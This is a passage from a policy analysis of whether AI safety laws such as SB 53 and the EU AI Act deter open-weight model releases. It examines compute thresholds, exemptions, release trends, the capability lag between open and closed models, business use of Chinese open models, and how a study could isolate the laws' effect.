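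Companies wrote both of the "plausible" rules for themselves. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss before SB 53 became law and before the EU's rules for general-purpose models applied, so removing those laws would not have brought the model out sooner.

The comparison also over-represents rules that are unlikely to stop an open release. The provisions most likely to stop one, the bans on unreasonably risky releases in SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act, never took effect. The state laws enacted instead are good evidence about the effects of transparency rules, but not about what either ban would have done.

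### Which open models the rules reach

An open release is evidence that a rule is harmless only if the rule covered the model. The table gives some estimates of the compute developers used, made by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, along with Meta's own figure for Llama 3.1 405B.

| Model | Access | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely |
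| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely |
| Qwen3-Max | Closed | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's figure |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative |

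Llama 3.1 405B is the only open model here above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and none reaches the American threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25. It estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first to pass 10^26, in February 2025, and projected that about 30 notable models would be above that level by the start of 2027.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated training compute is only 3% below the EU's threshold, and the estimate is too rough to establish which side the model is on. A developer might keep training compute just below the threshold to avoid regulation, but a single model could also be there by chance.

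The largest open models of late 2026 are harder to place. Moonshot describes Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as the largest open-weight model to date, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*. Total size does not determine training compute, which depends on how many parameters the model uses at a time and how much text it trains on. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at a time. If Meta trained it on 40 trillion tokens, as it did Llama 4 Scout, the usual rough calculation gives:

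6 × (42 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Muse Spark Open may therefore be subject to the EU's strictest duties while remaining far below California's threshold.

These estimates weaken arguments on both sides. Open releases that the strictest duties never covered offer little support to defenders of the rules. Critics can't blame those duties for burdening such models directly either, though a developer might have kept a model small to avoid them.

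### How different exemptions treat a large open developer

Suppose a company with $3 billion in annual revenue spends $300 million to train a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, then publishes the weights for free with no limits on use. The model is above every compute threshold in these laws and proposals, but the company's duties would depend heavily on how legislators wrote the exemptions.

An exemption for open models could free this company from all of the rules or none of them, depending on how it is written. The August 2026 testing plan exempts all open models, even one that is very good at breaking into computer networks. The AI Act's exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes that this model does. The European exemption therefore protects developers of weaker open models but gives a frontier developer no reason to publish its model's weights.

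A compute threshold exempts anyone who trains a model below it, whether open or closed, so it would not help the company. It also misses models that are unusually dangerous for their size. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Epoch estimates that Z.ai trained GLM-4.7, an earlier model in the series, with 4.4 × 10^24 operations. If GLM-5.3 used no more than twice that, it would fall below even the EU's threshold.

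The company would meet California's revenue threshold, but it would not if its revenue were $300 million and nothing else changed. The threshold protects start-ups, but it also exempts well-funded ones. Anthropic's proposal would cover those that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

Fine-tuning thresholds protect the people who modify a model, but not the company that publishes it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu (Z.ai) with a few thousand dollars of compute. Someone who did the same to our company's model would be far below SB 1047's $10 million threshold and the EU's one-third threshold, so nobody would have to test the modified copy.

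If a company's duties depended on what it controls, it would still have to test a model before release, but it would not have duties afterward that it cannot carry out. However, copies held by others would be unsupervised.

A sensible law could combine these designs by using compute and financial resources to determine who has duties, and control over the model to determine which duties continue after release. It would still need a standard for whether a developer may publish a model when testing finds that cheap fine-tuning makes it dangerous. A ban would be a barrier to open release, but without one the developer could release the dangerous model. Exempting smaller developers or modifiers doesn't resolve that choice.

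### Releases over time

Visible open-weight releases by American companies did not decline as safety rules took effect, though one would expect a decline if the rules were driving those companies away from open weights. Meta helped popularise open language models with Llama in 2023, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. In 2025, Meta released Llama 4 and OpenAI released gpt-oss. In 2026, the first year of SB 53, Google released Gemma 4 in April, Thinking Machines its first model in July, Meta new open models in August and October, and Amazon Ergo in December.

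In Europe, Mistral published Mistral 7B in September 2023 and Mixtral 8x22B in April 2024, and it has kept publishing models since the AI Act's model rules took effect. In China, Baichuan and Alibaba were already publishing models in 2023, before DeepSeek's R1 attracted worldwide attention in early 2025. Stanford's HAI institute notes that Baidu also began to release weights after pursuing a closed strategy.

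The American record shows no general retreat from openness, but safety rules could still have affected the strongest models, which OpenAI and Google keep closed. A list of releases could miss that effect because it omits models that companies decided to withhold and counts a small model the same as a large one.

### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI found that open models lagged behind the best models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. From January to late May 2026, the average was four months.

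To calculate the lag, Epoch AI takes the strongest open model available on each day, according to an index that combines many benchmarks. It then finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The test is lenient because the open model has to win in only 5% of simulated versions of the scores. If its score has to be strictly higher, the lag for 2026 grows from four months to six.

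Other measurements suggest a larger gap. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The Decoder reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated in May that Chinese models were about eight months behind American ones. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps partly because outside hosting companies run some open models badly during private tests.

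A single capability can spread faster than these averages suggest. An American developer said in September, either to the House Homeland Security Committee or publicly, that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release.

The increase in the lag from three to four months is too small to show that rules slowed open development, since choosing a stricter test alone adds two months. The lag is also a poor measure of American releases. In early 2026 the leading open models in Epoch's data came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, so a California law could have stopped every strong American open release without changing the lag.

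### Who uses open models

The House committee and the House select committee on China published their joint report on 20 November 2026. They found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, though much of this use is hard to track.

One of the report's figures comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes users' requests to different AI models. Uren (2026), who reviewed the report for Lawfare, writes that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) also gives 60%, but as the share of American companies' tokens that went to Chinese models in July.

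Neither figure is a share of the whole American market. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* notes that OpenRouter's users tend to be cost-conscious independent developers and start-ups, which probably exaggerates the popularity of cheap models. Token counts also measure volume, so one company running an automated task can outweigh thousands of occasional users. Free offers can change the totals quickly, and Sinolytics describes a week when token volume rose by about 150% after two of them. But OpenRouter has no data on models that companies run on their own computers, so its figures could also understate the use of open weights.

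The committees' other evidence has limits too. They obtained documents and briefings from only three companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They also relied on classified briefings and closed meetings that readers cannot check. The chairmen already held a view when they began, writing that they opened the inquiry because they believed Chinese AI was following the same path as Huawei's network equipment.

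The report is still fairly good evidence that demand for open models is strong and that American developers have left much of it to competitors. The companies cited cost, performance and flexibility, and Uren notes that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token. The committees did not set out to learn why American developers withhold weights. Their main remedy, as Uren describes it, is public computing, shared testing facilities, government purchases, and legal access to frontier models for training. These measures would help developers that lack money or customers, which is a different problem from excessive safety rules.

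### Why American companies keep their best weights private

Developers were withholding model weights before the safety rules existed. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own service in 2020, three years before it asked the Senate for licensing. Leading developers may still withhold weights to protect revenue, recover training costs, prevent copying or act on their own judgement about safety.

Lost revenue explains more than any other factor. Once a company publishes a model, others can sell access to it without having paid for its training. When Willison (2026) wrote about Kimi K3 in July, seven providers already offered it on OpenRouter. Moonshot tries to recover some of this income through its licence, which requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this condition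 would probably disqualify Kimi K3 from the AI Act's exemption for open models, so Moonshot apparently valued the hosting income more than the exemption.

Training costs add to this pressure because the company has to earn the money back, but they cannot explain the choice alone, since a closed model costs as much to train as an open one. The final training run is only a small part of the expense. Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up about 12% of research and development computing at MiniMax, a Chinese developer, excluding its Hailuo models. At that ratio, a company that spends $100 million on final runs would spend about $820 million on research and development computing in total.

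Companies also fear that competitors will copy their models through distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information to detect it, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Keeping weights private does not prevent distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee describes Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from closed American models. But a closed developer can at least block those accounts. If the weights are public, a competitor can generate unlimited outputs or build on the model itself, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5. The fear of being copied is a good reason for a leading company to stay closed, though it is hard to separate from the fear of losing revenue.

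Safety is a convincing explanation for keeping the strongest models closed. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos even as a closed service, which a company concerned only with sales would have had little reason to do. Safety explains much less about old models. The first version of GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch's index, below DeepSeek V3, which scores 133 and has been downloadable since December 2024. A general index does not measure dangerous abilities directly, but publishing GPT-4 would probably add little risk. Epoch still lists it as available only through OpenAI's service. A better explanation is that OpenAI wants to protect trade secrets or has nothing to gain from publishing the model.

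Factors other than regulation are therefore enough to explain why American companies keep most of their best models closed. Regulation could still change a close decision, for example at a company that earns its money from other products and has a model with uncertain test results.

### Why Chinese releases are an imperfect comparison

Chinese developers differ from American ones in several ways besides safety rules, so their releases may not show what American companies would do without such rules. The Chinese government has directed the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee, and state funds and subsidised computing help leading developers bear heavy losses. An American company under the same rules as Chinese developers but without that support might still keep its models closed.

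Chinese companies also have less computing power to serve customers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing Kimi K3 would let Moonshot use computers that other companies had already bought. OpenAI has less need for this because it has far more capacity of its own. A company trying to catch up also gives up less revenue by publishing, because fewer customers would have paid a premium for its model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which studies how financial markets react to model releases, warns that open models tend to be further from the frontier and that Chinese companies are more likely to publish them. A simple comparison of China and the United States does not separate these effects.

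Chinese companies also keep some models closed. Alibaba released Qwen3-235B openly but kept the larger Qwen3-Max closed, much as American companies do. Baidu moved towards openness while remaining in China. The EU's AI Act and, in principle, California's SB 53 can also apply to Chinese developers.

### A study that could isolate the effect

A researcher could compare developers that SB 53 covers with similar ones it does not, before and after the law took effect in January 2026. Events that affected both groups, such as a sudden rise in demand for open models, would then largely cancel out. Suppose each group released 20 models in each period:

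| Developers | Open releases before | Open releases after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by SB 53 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | −10 points |
| Not covered | 14 of 20 (70%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | −5 points |

The estimated effect of the law would be the difference between the two changes, a fall of five percentage points. But if the covered developers had published one more model, the estimate would be zero. The real number of models above 10^26 operations is also small, so a study of releases alone could detect only a very large effect.

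The researcher would have to use information from before the law passed to decide which developers it covers. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the AI Act's recitals, developers allocate computing resources well before training and should know in advance whether they will cross a threshold. A company that trains a smaller model to avoid SB 53 has responded to the law, so counting it as uncovered would hide the law's effect. Covered and uncovered developers should also have had similar trends before 2026 and been similarly far from the frontier.

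Some model families include both open and closed versions, so researchers should record access to each version separately, as *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) does where it can identify the release. Researchers should also record delays, missing capabilities and licences that exclude particular regions. To test the third condition for a barrier, they should check whether the same developers' closed models were similarly delayed.

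Even a large study of this kind would measure only what SB 53 added, because major developers had already adopted safety frameworks and the EU's rules had applied since August 2025. New York's law will be hard to study separately because the same companies are subject to both laws, and weights published anywhere are available in both states.

The best evidence would come from decisions that never became public. When a large developer starts training a model, it could confidentially record whether it plans to publish the weights, when, and with what capabilities. If the plan changed, the developer would add the reason and the test results or legal advice behind the decision. Independent researchers could then compare companies that are subject to safety rules with companies that aren't, and check whether the stated reasons matched the documents. A company might still write its records with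 a future dispute in mind, but inventing a reason afterwards would be harder.
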